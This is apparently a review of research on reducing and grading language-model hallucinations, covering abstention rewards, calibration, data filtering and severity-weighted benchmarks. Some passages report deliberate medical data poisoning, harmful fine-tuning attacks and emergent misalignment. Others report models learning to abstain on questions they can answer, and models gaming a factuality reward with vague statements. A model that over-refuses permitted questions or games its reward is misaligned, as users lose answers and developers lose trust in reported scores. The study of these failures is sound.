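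Later work found that the three-valued reward can make models too cautious. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *KARL* that abstaining always has the advantage in a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, and that such groups dominate what the model learns about abstention early in training. The model may end up abstaining on everything, at which point every answer in a group earns the same reward and learning stops.

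Their alternative reward depends on whether the model got the question right in any of its attempts. If it did, right answers earn +1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If it didn't, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. Training first uses a right-or-wrong reward on part of the data, so that the model explores what it knows before it learns to abstain. The table shows Llama3.1-8B's results on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions it did not see in training.

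| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| Gao and colleagues' reward | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% |

Gao and colleagues' method strikes the better balance on their combined score, as they claim. Compared with the three-valued reward, it raises right answers by 18.7 points and errors by 5.5 points, so it is better only if an error is weighted less than 3.4 times as heavily as a right answer. It is far from obvious that errors on biomedical questions should be weighted that lightly, and the study did not grade them by severity.

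Under their reward, a wrong answer also scores no lower than an abstention whenever another attempt succeeded. This encourages the model to guess on questions it gets right only some of the time, which could lengthen the tail within a prompt.

Other successors make the abstention reward vary more smoothly. In *TIAR* (2026), the reward is +1 when every attempt at a question fails, and it falls as more attempts succeed, reaching −1 when they all do. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) bases the reward on the model's chance of being right, as estimated before this stage of training, and adjusts it if the model moves toward refusing every question. These formulas depend on how likely an error is, but not on how much harm it would do.

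### How a penalty can fail in training

A higher error penalty is meant to make a model more careful about dangerous questions. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models with a range of penalties and found that this worked as intended, and the resulting trade-off carried over to a set of medical questions not used in training. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalties can also stop a model from answering questions it can answer correctly.

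The problem arises when the training questions are so hard that answering all of them would lose points on average. Each hard question then makes the model less likely to answer questions in general, including easy ones. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model should limit this. But as the probability of answering approaches zero, the effects of the penalty and the reward on training both shrink towards zero, so the model gets stuck rarely answering.

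Che and colleagues showed this on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% on 500 questions it could handle. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. In control runs where the hard questions earned no reward or penalty, the median stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

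The training mixtures were built to meet the conditions for collapse, so the experiment doesn't show how often collapse happens in practice. A developer could easily miss it, though, because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering and so stops losing points.

GRPO can also remove the effect of a penalty's size. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, abstaining seven times and giving one wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 99, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels the penalty's size. Che and colleagues prove this for groups with a single attempted answer, and the same arithmetic applies to any group whose rewards take only two values.

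To reflect severity, a developer could set a penalty of 99 for errors on dosage questions and 1 for errors on trivia, but in such groups the two penalties would have the same effect on training. Versions of the method that subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation avoid this problem.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each fixed penalty produces one balance between accuracy and abstention, so a developer for whom errors are more or less harmful generally has to retrain the model or choose another.

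### Scoring stated confidence

A model that reports its confidence lets developers choose the threshold after training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence, c, between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and the same answer with 10% confidence earns −0.01.

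Damani and colleagues prove that the expected reward is highest when a model gives the answer most likely to be right and reports that answer's true probability of being right as its confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the best confidence to report is p, and the expected reward is then p². A model therefore gains nothing by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence, because the expected reward is 0.

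They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs from most of the training examples. The table compares their reward with a right-or-wrong reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| | Right-or-wrong reward | Confidence-scored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
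| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The two models make about the same number of errors on HotpotQA, but the second model's confidence is much more informative. Whether this counts as fewer hallucinations depends on whether a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 20% is still "presented as fact".

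A hospital could use the same model but require 99% confidence for a dosage and 50% for a general question, which is an advantage for preventing severe errors. But training does little to correct small errors at high confidence. A model that says 99% when its true chance is 95% loses only 0.0016 points on average. With an error penalty of 99, the same overconfidence would lead it to answer a question with an expected score of −4. The calibration error on unfamiliar datasets was 0.21, so a 99% threshold would not be reliable there. Damani and colleagues did not measure severity.

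Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward with extra weight on correctness, so that the model has more reason to improve on hard questions. The model answers every question in training and abstains only in use, when its confidence is below the threshold. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions, and 94% of those answers were right. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state and haven't tested whether the method works when the model states its confidence in words.

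### Checking answers against documents

Long answers need a different approach, because one answer can contain dozens of claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, retrieve web documents and have a judge model look for contradictions between them and the answer. The reward is

r = 1 if the documents contradict nothing in the answer, and 0 otherwise

They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and with two alternatives: a judge model's rating of overall quality and VeriScore, which checks each claim for support in the documents. The table gives the per-claim rate for long answers and the per-answer rate for short ones. The last column is a judge model's score for general helpfulness in chat.

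| Reward | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training on the quality rating slightly increased errors in long answers. Training on VeriScore reduced them, but the model learned to write true but vague or irrelevant statements, and its chat score fell. With the contradiction check, the model mostly left out claims it would have got wrong. Its biographies averaged 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On a set of obscure factual questions, it abstained 55% of the time, but when Chen and colleagues required an answer, it was as accurate as before.

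These are large improvements in the average, but Chen and colleagues did not measure severity either. Their reward also has gaps that could matter for severe errors. A single trivial mistake sets an answer's reward to 0, so adding a dangerous mistake does not reduce the reward further. An invented claim does not lower the reward if none of the retrieved documents mention the subject.

### One answer under every reward

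Suppose someone asks for a child's dose of a medicine, and the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If it is wrong, the dose is ten times too high. The table assumes the retrieval check catches the error.

| Reward | If right | If wrong | "I don't know" | Expected reward for answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Three-valued, penalty of 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.40 |
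| Gao and colleagues, another attempt was right | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.40 |
| Confidence-scored, model states 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Confidence-scored, model states 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Retrieval check | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Three-valued, penalty of 99 | 1 | −99 | 0 | −69 |

The right-or-wrong reward favours giving the dose. Gao and colleagues' reward does too in this case, because abstaining would earn −1. The three-valued reward favours abstaining, and the confidence-scored reward favours giving the dose with a warning that it is probably wrong.

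The retrieval check always gives "I don't know" full marks, so a model could maximize that reward by never answering. The penalty for drifting from the original model prevents this. When Chen and colleagues made that penalty too weak, the model's answers became short and uninformative.

Every score in the table, except in the last row, would be the same if the question were about the year a film came out.

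### Rewards that weight errors by severity

Some researchers have put weights on errors, but the weights often stand for something other than harm. The medical model in *Baichuan-M3* (2026) loses more reward for false claims that are central to its answer. The penalty is

R_fact = −(total weight of false or unverified claims) / (total weight of all claims)

where a claim's weight is its similarity in meaning to the closest sentence in the answer. This is meant to stop the model from hiding a central error among many true but pointless statements. A lethal detail mentioned in passing could still get a low weight.

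Other parts of the design may also affect rare errors. The penalty for false claims nearly vanishes when an answer's score for medical quality is below 0.75, so that the model can learn to reason before it learns caution. To save time, the system reuses earlier fact-checks for claims with similar meanings. Its developers acknowledge that it can confuse claims that differ slightly in dosage, but they say that the weighting addresses this.

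In image captioning, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) penalizes invented facts and wrong counts more than poor wording, so it ranks errors by type rather than by consequence. *RadHiera* (2025) comes closer to weighting errors by harm. It trains a model to write radiology reports and gives more weight to critical conditions, such as a collapsed lung, in the section that states the diagnosis. It reports better diagnostic accuracy, which is an average measure.

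In customer support, *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) replaced a judge model's overall compliance score with a weighted list of violations. The hallucination rate fell to 8.1%. The share of cases that the system answered in text rose from 78.2% to 89.3%, so the drop didn't come from answering less often. The overall rate doesn't show whether the errors with the highest weights also became less common.

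The clearest comparison of severe and mild errors comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Information Seeking*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose which question to ask a patient next, and a separate statistical model then made the diagnosis. The experiment isolates the effect of the weights given to severe and mild errors, although it didn't use reinforcement learning and the errors were missed diagnoses rather than false statements.

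To produce the training examples, they ranked the possible questions by how much each was likely to reduce the expected penalty for a wrong diagnosis. In one version, every wrong diagnosis had a penalty of 1. In the other, the penalty ranged from 1 for the mildest disease to 3 for the most severe. The table gives the number of missed diagnoses among 1,000 simulated patients, calculated from the published rates.

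| Cost of a wrong diagnosis | Severe conditions missed (of 667) | Milder conditions missed (of 333) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 46 | 41 |
| 1 to 3, by severity | 29 | 40 |

Weighting by severity cut severe misses by more than a third and left milder ones almost unchanged. The model also asked slightly fewer questions.

Another of their tests did show a trade-off between missing severe conditions and missing milder ones. It compared the severity-weighted version with one that chose questions to reduce uncertainty, and both had to ask exactly 15 questions. The severity-weighted version missed about 26 severe conditions and 28 milder ones, while the other version missed about 30 and 23. Overall accuracy was nearly identical, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

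This result is encouraging, but there is good reason not to generalize from it. The main comparison comes from a single training run. Two-thirds of the patients had conditions that count as severe, so the severe errors were not rare. Both versions also stopped asking questions according to a rule based on the severity weights, which may have favoured the version trained with those weights.

### When abstaining is the severe failure

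Most of these rewards treat an abstention as harmless, or even as a success. But if someone describes the symptoms of a stroke and the model declines to answer, the delay in treatment could do more harm than a wrong answer to most other questions, and an error count would not include the abstention.

Training can make a model abstain too often. Gao and colleagues found that the three-valued reward led Qwen2.5-7B to abstain on 83.0% of a set of general factual questions, while its share of correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. These figures don't measure the importance of the questions it stopped answering.

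A reward can penalize abstaining. With an error penalty of 99, the confidence threshold for answering is 99% if abstaining carries no penalty, but it falls to 49% if leaving the person without an answer carries a penalty of 50. A model may therefore need to be much less cautious in an emergency than the severity of a wrong answer alone would suggest. A response that says "I can't diagnose this, but call an ambulance now" would avoid much of the harm from both a wrong answer and no answer, but a reward that has categories only for right, wrong and "I don't know" can't account for it.

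*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test for AI agents, measures both excessive abstention and failure to abstain, and treats them as equally problematic. Measuring both would detect a model that had simply stopped acting, but equal weights would be wrong wherever one failure does much more harm than the other. Li and colleagues penalize abstention, but the penalty is 0.5 whatever the patient has, so abstaining when the disease is life-threatening is penalized no more than abstaining when it is mild.

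## Experiments that change the training data

Changing the reward mostly affects when a model answers, but changing the training data can also affect what it knows, so in principle it could replace a dangerous error with a correct answer. Most experiments that change the training data measure only average error. The main exceptions used deliberately false medical text. Harmful answers became more common in those experiments, while scores on standard medical tests hardly changed.

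### Repeating facts

Kalai and colleagues' bound relates a base model's errors to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship on data where they controlled that share.

In the first experiment, each training example was a film fact that listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A very simple model predicted each item from the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

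Researchers fine-tuned small language models on 10,000 synthetic biographies and measured two kinds of error. The hallucination rate was the share of false statements when the model wrote freely. Inaccuracy was the share of wrong answers when the model was asked for a particular fact, such as a named person's birthday.

In the main experiment, about 28% of the facts appeared once. After two-thirds of the training, Miao and Kearns picked 5% of the examples at random and repeated each one ten times. The hallucination rate of T5-Small, one of the models, fell by about 40%.

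However, changing the training data worsened calibration (in the sense used in the proofs), and calibration did not recover. Inaccuracy stayed at roughly its earlier level, whereas it kept falling slowly under ordinary training.

Miao and Kearns think the model becomes overconfident about the repeated facts, so it outputs them more often and outputs fewer facts it is uncertain about. Suppose half of what a model writes is false. If repetition causes 30% of its output to be about people it describes without error, the hallucination rate falls to 35%, although the model is no more accurate about anyone else.

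Repetition did not make the model better at supplying particular facts, so it is little help when the user chooses the subject, such as an obscure drug interaction. Miao and Kearns did not grade errors by severity, but if their explanation is right, the average hallucination rate could fall a lot without much change in severe errors on obscure questions.

The 40% figure also may not apply to today's chatbots. Most share GPT-2's basic design, and in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination. Repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%, and repetition at both stages made almost no difference.

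### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

The example answers in supervised fine-tuning often contain facts that the base model never learned. People often worry that imitating these answers teaches the model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on.

The researchers asked Google's PaLM 2-S thousands of short questions, such as where a town is, and repeated each one many times. They sorted the facts by how often the model was right, then fine-tuned copies of the model on different groups of facts. The table gives accuracy on new test questions when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, and again after 50 passes through the data. "Well-known facts" are test questions that the original model consistently got right.

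| Facts in the fine-tuning data | All questions, at peak | All questions, after 50 passes | Well-known facts, at peak | Well-known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently right before | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes right before | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Never right before | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The model learned unknown facts slowly, and most of the damage came after it had learned them, when its error rate on well-known facts rose from about 4% to 44%. Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of this. However, a model trained only on the best-known facts reached just 60% accuracy at its peak on questions it had sometimes got right before, compared with 70% for a model trained on facts of that kind.

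Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that fine-tuning encourages hallucinations because the model forgets facts it knew. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. Its accuracy on other facts it had known fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When they left out the unknown facts, there was no such drop.

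They also found a way to teach new facts with much less forgetting. They saved a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then penalized the model during later training when its output probabilities differed from the copy's. This reduced the drop from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned only slightly fewer new facts than without the penalty.

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but never by more than four points with codes. They attribute the difference to the model storing similar names in overlapping ways, so that learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to put Milan in Greece.

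This could matter for severe errors because many drug names are alike. For example, hydroxyzine is an antihistamine, while hydralazine lowers blood pressure. If drug names interfere as place names do, teaching a model about a new drug could damage what it knows about an older one with a similar name, and the average hallucination rate across all medical questions might barely change. Kaplan and colleagues did not test drug names or measure the severity of errors.

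### Removing facts the model doesn't know

A developer can instead rewrite the training answers to contain only facts the base model can already recall. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this on ordinary instruction data. They split each answer into claims and asked the base model several questions about each one. They counted a claim as known if the model could recall it consistently.

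In their most controlled comparison, they varied the share of known claims in the training data but kept the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. Each trained model then wrote biographies of 500 people. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Known claims in training | People the model declined to describe | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Error rate per claim |
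|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,490 | 48% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,540 | 61% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,730 | 61% |

Training only on known claims more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but the model also declined to describe 43% of the people and made far fewer supported claims. Removing only some of the unknown claims had little effect, with about the same error rate when 50% were removed as when none were. The comparison used one model and one dataset.

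How a developer decides what the model knows also matters. Replacing the training answers with the base model's own answers did not reduce errors, presumably because those answers contained errors too. Questioning the model about each claim worked best. On biographies, almost all the extra refusals were about people for whom an ordinarily trained model had hallucinated.

Becker and colleagues count every claim equally, which could hide a problem in medicine. Suppose a training answer describes the common uses of a drug and then warns of a rare, lethal interaction. If the base model knows the uses but not the interaction, this kind of rewriting would delete only the warning. The model would learn to give a fluent, accurate answer without it, and its error rate per claim would look excellent because omissions don't count as false claims.

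### False medical text and unchanged test scores

Alber and colleagues at New York University published the best-known experiment on harmful training data in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They replaced a small part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text, with false medical text and compared models trained on the altered and original versions.

According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained more than 14 million references to these topics. The researchers first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. The resulting models gave more false information about the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

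The team then lowered the share of false text to look for a level that did no harm. TechSpot reports that when false text made up 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8% at the same share. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* links that rise to replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation. The 7% is a share of answers and the 4.8% is an increase, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

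The altered models did about as well as the control models on all five medical benchmarks the team used. Neither changing the prompts nor further instruction training solved the problem of harmful output. A program that checked the models' medical statements against a database of established relationships worked better. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless.

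A benchmark can miss such a change. If an exam has 1,000 questions, ten of them about vaccines, and the false text makes the model fail 7% of those ten, its expected score falls by 0.7 of a question, or 0.07 percentage points. The exam may also not test the particular falsehoods the model has absorbed.

This is a clear case of harmful errors rising while an average holds steady, though the average was a benchmark score, not a hallucination rate. The researchers deliberately added the false text to the training data, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces the same pattern. They note, however, that the web already contains plenty of medical misinformation and that even curated medical databases contain outdated treatments.

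Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, found a similar gap with a much higher proportion of harmful training data. They fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o on sound answers to real patient notes and another only on answers that recommended harmful drug combinations. The last three columns show accuracy on medical benchmarks.

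| Fine-tuning data | Dangerous drug combinations recommended | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 0.5% | 80.8% | 73.1% | 67.7% |
| Harmful answers | 60.2% | 80.2% | 71.7% | 61.2% |

The drop on PubMedQA is hard to explain by chance, but it would have been a poor warning sign, because another GPT-4o model, which Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned on sound recommendations for diagnostic tests, scored 61.6% on the same benchmark.

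Yang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning needs a substantial share of harmful examples to change a model's behaviour this way, and that the effect grows with the share. That share is much larger than Alber and colleagues' 0.001%, but the two thresholds aren't directly comparable, because Alber and colleagues altered the text that models learned from at the start, while Yang and colleagues altered the data used later in fine-tuning.

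### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful answer can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The misbehaviour often isn't a false statement, so its rates are not hallucination rates, but they still show how far the effects of a few bad examples can spread.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports emergent misalignment after training on wrong answers in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misbehaviour than obviously wrong ones, and they are presumably harder to filter out.

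In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers tested three models on 168 prompts from outside the subject of their training, with eight answers to each prompt. After training on bad medical advice, 26.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice.

The rate of misaligned answers also depends on the question. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning and misaligned ones more than 40% of the time afterwards. Among the 44 test questions, those about safety and harm generally had the highest rates. A check that used only everyday questions would therefore have underestimated how often the model gave misaligned answers to the questions where they mattered most.

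Developers rarely train only on bad advice, and mixing in other data helps a great deal. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat, and only one of six models showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%, give or take 8 points. The other five had negligible rates on a test of ten prompts. But a test that small could easily miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers, which would still mean 1,000 failures in a million conversations.

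### What filtering, repeating and adding examples can reach

Filtering can prevent errors that a model copies from false text. It can't prevent errors about facts missing from the text, and it is difficult when false text is rare. Suppose 0.001% of documents are false and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It would delete about 1,000 good documents for every false one it caught. If some of those were the only sources for obscure medical facts, the filter would create new gaps in the training data.

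Correcting bad examples may work better than deleting them. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat. Replacing a quarter of the bad answers with correct ones reduced emergent misalignment by about a third and improved the model's answers to new medical questions. Deleting the same examples had little measurable effect. Correction still requires finding the bad examples, and the tool Epifano tried for this failed its test.

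Repetition can help with facts that are in the training data but that the model has learned poorly. Miao and Kearns chose the facts to repeat at random, and they suggest that repeating facts that appear only once might work better. A developer could instead repeat the facts that would be most harmful to get wrong, such as maximum doses.

Only a limited number of facts can be repeated this way, because repeating 5% of the examples ten times makes them about a third of the training text at that stage. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong. This is harmless with a film title, but giving one drug's maximum dose for another could itself be a severe error.

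Of these methods, only adding new examples can fill a gap in what the model knows. But many facts that are dangerous to get wrong, such as drug interactions, follow no pattern, like birthdays, so each one may need its own examples. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that adding examples may also damage what the model already knows unless the developer guards against it.

Training examples that show a model how to behave can generalize more widely than examples that teach it facts. When Shi and colleagues mixed unanswerable maths problems into training, the model also learned to decline unanswerable factual questions. Similarly, examples that teach a model to check a dose or refer the user to a pharmacist might lead it to do so for many drugs, including drugs that appear in none of the examples.

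Training a model on too many examples of danger can make it overestimate how common danger is. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) describes this problem in hallucination detectors, models that mark false passages in other models' answers. When 96% of a detector's training examples contained hallucinations, it reported too many in text that had few. The paper recommends including enough rare error types while preserving, or explicitly modelling, the mix expected in use. A chatbot trained mainly on dangerous prescriptions could similarly object to safe ones.

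### Why rare cases are hard to learn

Models learn rarely mentioned facts last. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) followed small models as they learned synthetic biographies. The models first picked up general patterns, such as which birthplaces were common. They then made almost no progress for a long time before they began to learn facts about individual people.

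Including some people more often than others shortened that period, but the models took longer to learn about the people who appeared least. When training time is short, an uneven mix can therefore produce a model that learns more facts in total but fewer about rare subjects. Zucchet and colleagues also found that as soon as models started to learn about individuals, they began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data.

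Standard training makes this harder to fix because it minimizes the average loss across examples, without giving more weight to more harmful errors. A fact that appears in one of a million examples gets only about a millionth of the total weight.

A random sample of training questions may contain no examples of a rare case. If one question in 10,000 concerns a particular dangerous interaction, a random set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of including none about it. Developers can search for such questions or write their own, but they first have to know that the interaction exists.

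Researchers also need to keep some of the cases for testing. Suppose a hospital has records of 40 prescribing errors of one severe kind. If it trains a model on 30, it has 10 left to check whether the training worked. A model that still gets 10% of such cases wrong has a 35% chance of getting all 10 right.

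## Benchmarks and audits that grade errors by severity

Few training experiments grade errors by severity, and most benchmarks for comparing finished models don't either. A handful of studies from 2025 and 2026 do, and they give some evidence that models with similar error rates can differ in how severe their errors are. But the results depend heavily on the severity scale, the questions and the graders.

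### What current benchmarks count

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists two main measures of factuality. One is a leaderboard that checks models' summaries against the source text. The other is AA-Omniscience, which tests how well models recall facts and whether they abstain when they can't. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates language models.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 questions, which covers business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. Each question has one short, exact answer. Models get no search tools, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. A judge model then sorts the answers into right (c), partly right (p), wrong (i) and abstained (a), and three figures follow:

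accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index sets the error penalty at 1. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. Its denominator excludes questions the model got right, so it differs from both the per-answer rate and the per-claim rate.

This can make a model that knows more look worse. The table's last column and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.2 are calculated from the published figures.

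| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (newer question set) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5 gave wrong answers to the same share of all questions. Fable 5's hallucination rate is more than twice Haiku's because Fable 5 got most of the other questions right, while Haiku abstained on most of them.

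The figures for Fable 5 and 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which reported in September that Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured. The hallucination rate rose by nine points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, but the share of all questions answered wrongly rose by less than two points. The share answered correctly rose by the same amount, so the two models tied on the index.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, so scores on the new version, v1.1, are not comparable with earlier ones. Fable 5.2 has the highest index on the v1.1 leaderboard, at 67. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, so each answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 3 would lower Fable 5.2's score by about 24 points and either Gemini model's by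 at most about 8.

A model with only 1.7 billion parameters ranks third for hallucination rate, at 8%. In an earlier 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, a model with about a billion parameters came first, at 1%. A small model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to, and a program that always abstained would have a rate of 0%. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a program would also have scored 0 on the index, placing it fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

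Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in the overall index it uses to rank models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. With those weights, the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would add 0.18 points for accuracy and subtract 0.45 for hallucination, although the models tied on the index.

None of these figures includes severity. The grades depend on how close an answer is to the correct one, not on the consequences of using it. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per ton. The answer "25" counts as partly right and "28.0" as wrong.

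Artificial Analysis applies a severity threshold in Harvey LAB-AA, a test in which AI agents carry out 120 legal tasks. An agent gets no credit for a piece of work that contains a "material" hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. This separates material errors from trivial ones, but an agent that invents one important precedent scores the same as one that invents ten.

### A slope for the severity of errors

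Wang's ERRORQUAKE, published in June 2026, measures the severity of errors made by 21 open models. It tests them on questions in eight fields and scores every answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A wrong middle name scores 1, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, the wrong law in answer to a legal question scores 3, and an invented statute or court case scores 4.

Two judge models, neither of them the model being tested, score each answer. If their scores are within a point of each other, the final score is the average. Otherwise, a third judge also scores the answer, and the final score is the median of the three.

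Wang then borrows a formula from the study of earthquakes, where small tremors are common and large ones rare:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b × m

Here N(m) is the number of errors with a score of at least m, a reflects the total number of errors, and b is the slope. With each extra point of severity, errors become ten times rarer if b is 1, but only about three times rarer if b is 0.5. A lower slope therefore means that a larger share of the errors above the starting point are severe.

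To estimate b, Wang chooses a cutoff for each model, ignores the errors below it, and calculates

b = 0.434 / (average score above the cutoff − cutoff + 0.25)

The number 0.434 converts natural logarithms to base 10, and 0.25 corrects for the half-point steps between scores. Ministral-14B, for example, made 73 errors at or above its cutoff of 2.5, with an average score of 2.637, so its slope is 0.434/(2.637 − 2.5 + 0.25), or 1.12. The cutoff varies by model because it is the score that makes the formula fit best.

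Wang's main result is that models with similar error rates can have different slopes. In 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models, the error rates were within five percentage points of each other and the 95% confidence intervals for the slopes did not overlap. On this evidence, the error rate alone does not capture a real difference between models.

The figure of 85 relies on scores that Wang attributes to human consensus. The judge models' scores give 31, which has a much clearer basis. The study describes three people who rated 519 answers from 15 models, but 15 models make only 105 pairs, so those ratings can't be the source of a result about 210 pairs. Wang also mentions 186,521 human-consensus scores, but the appendix cited for them presents results from the judge models.

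### Two models with the same error rate

Wang's leading example compares DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B. Both made errors in about 59% of their answers, but DeepSeek's slope was 0.66 and Ministral's was 1.12. This suggests that DeepSeek's errors are more often severe.

The published counts do not support that. The next table converts Wang's rates per million questions back into numbers of errors, which shows that each model answered about 4,000 questions. It also gives each model's slope at several cutoffs. Most of these slopes are calculated here from the counts.

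| Score of at least | DeepSeek errors | Ministral errors | DeepSeek slope from this cutoff | Ministral slope from this cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2,340 | 2,340 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 599 | 831 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 277 | 399 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 44 | 73 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 3.0 | 17 | 17 | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 3 | – | – |

DeepSeek made fewer errors than Ministral at most of the higher severity levels and the same number at the rest. At 3.0 and above, where Wang classes errors as catastrophic, each model made 17 errors.

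The slopes differ mostly because they use different cutoffs. Wang lists a cutoff of 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral, so DeepSeek's slope describes nearly all of its errors, while Ministral's describes only the worst 3%. When both slopes start at 1.5 or 2.0, they are almost equal. Ministral has the lower slope when both start at 0.5. DeepSeek has the lower slope when both start at 2.5, but so few errors are above that cutoff that the difference is only about as large as its standard error.

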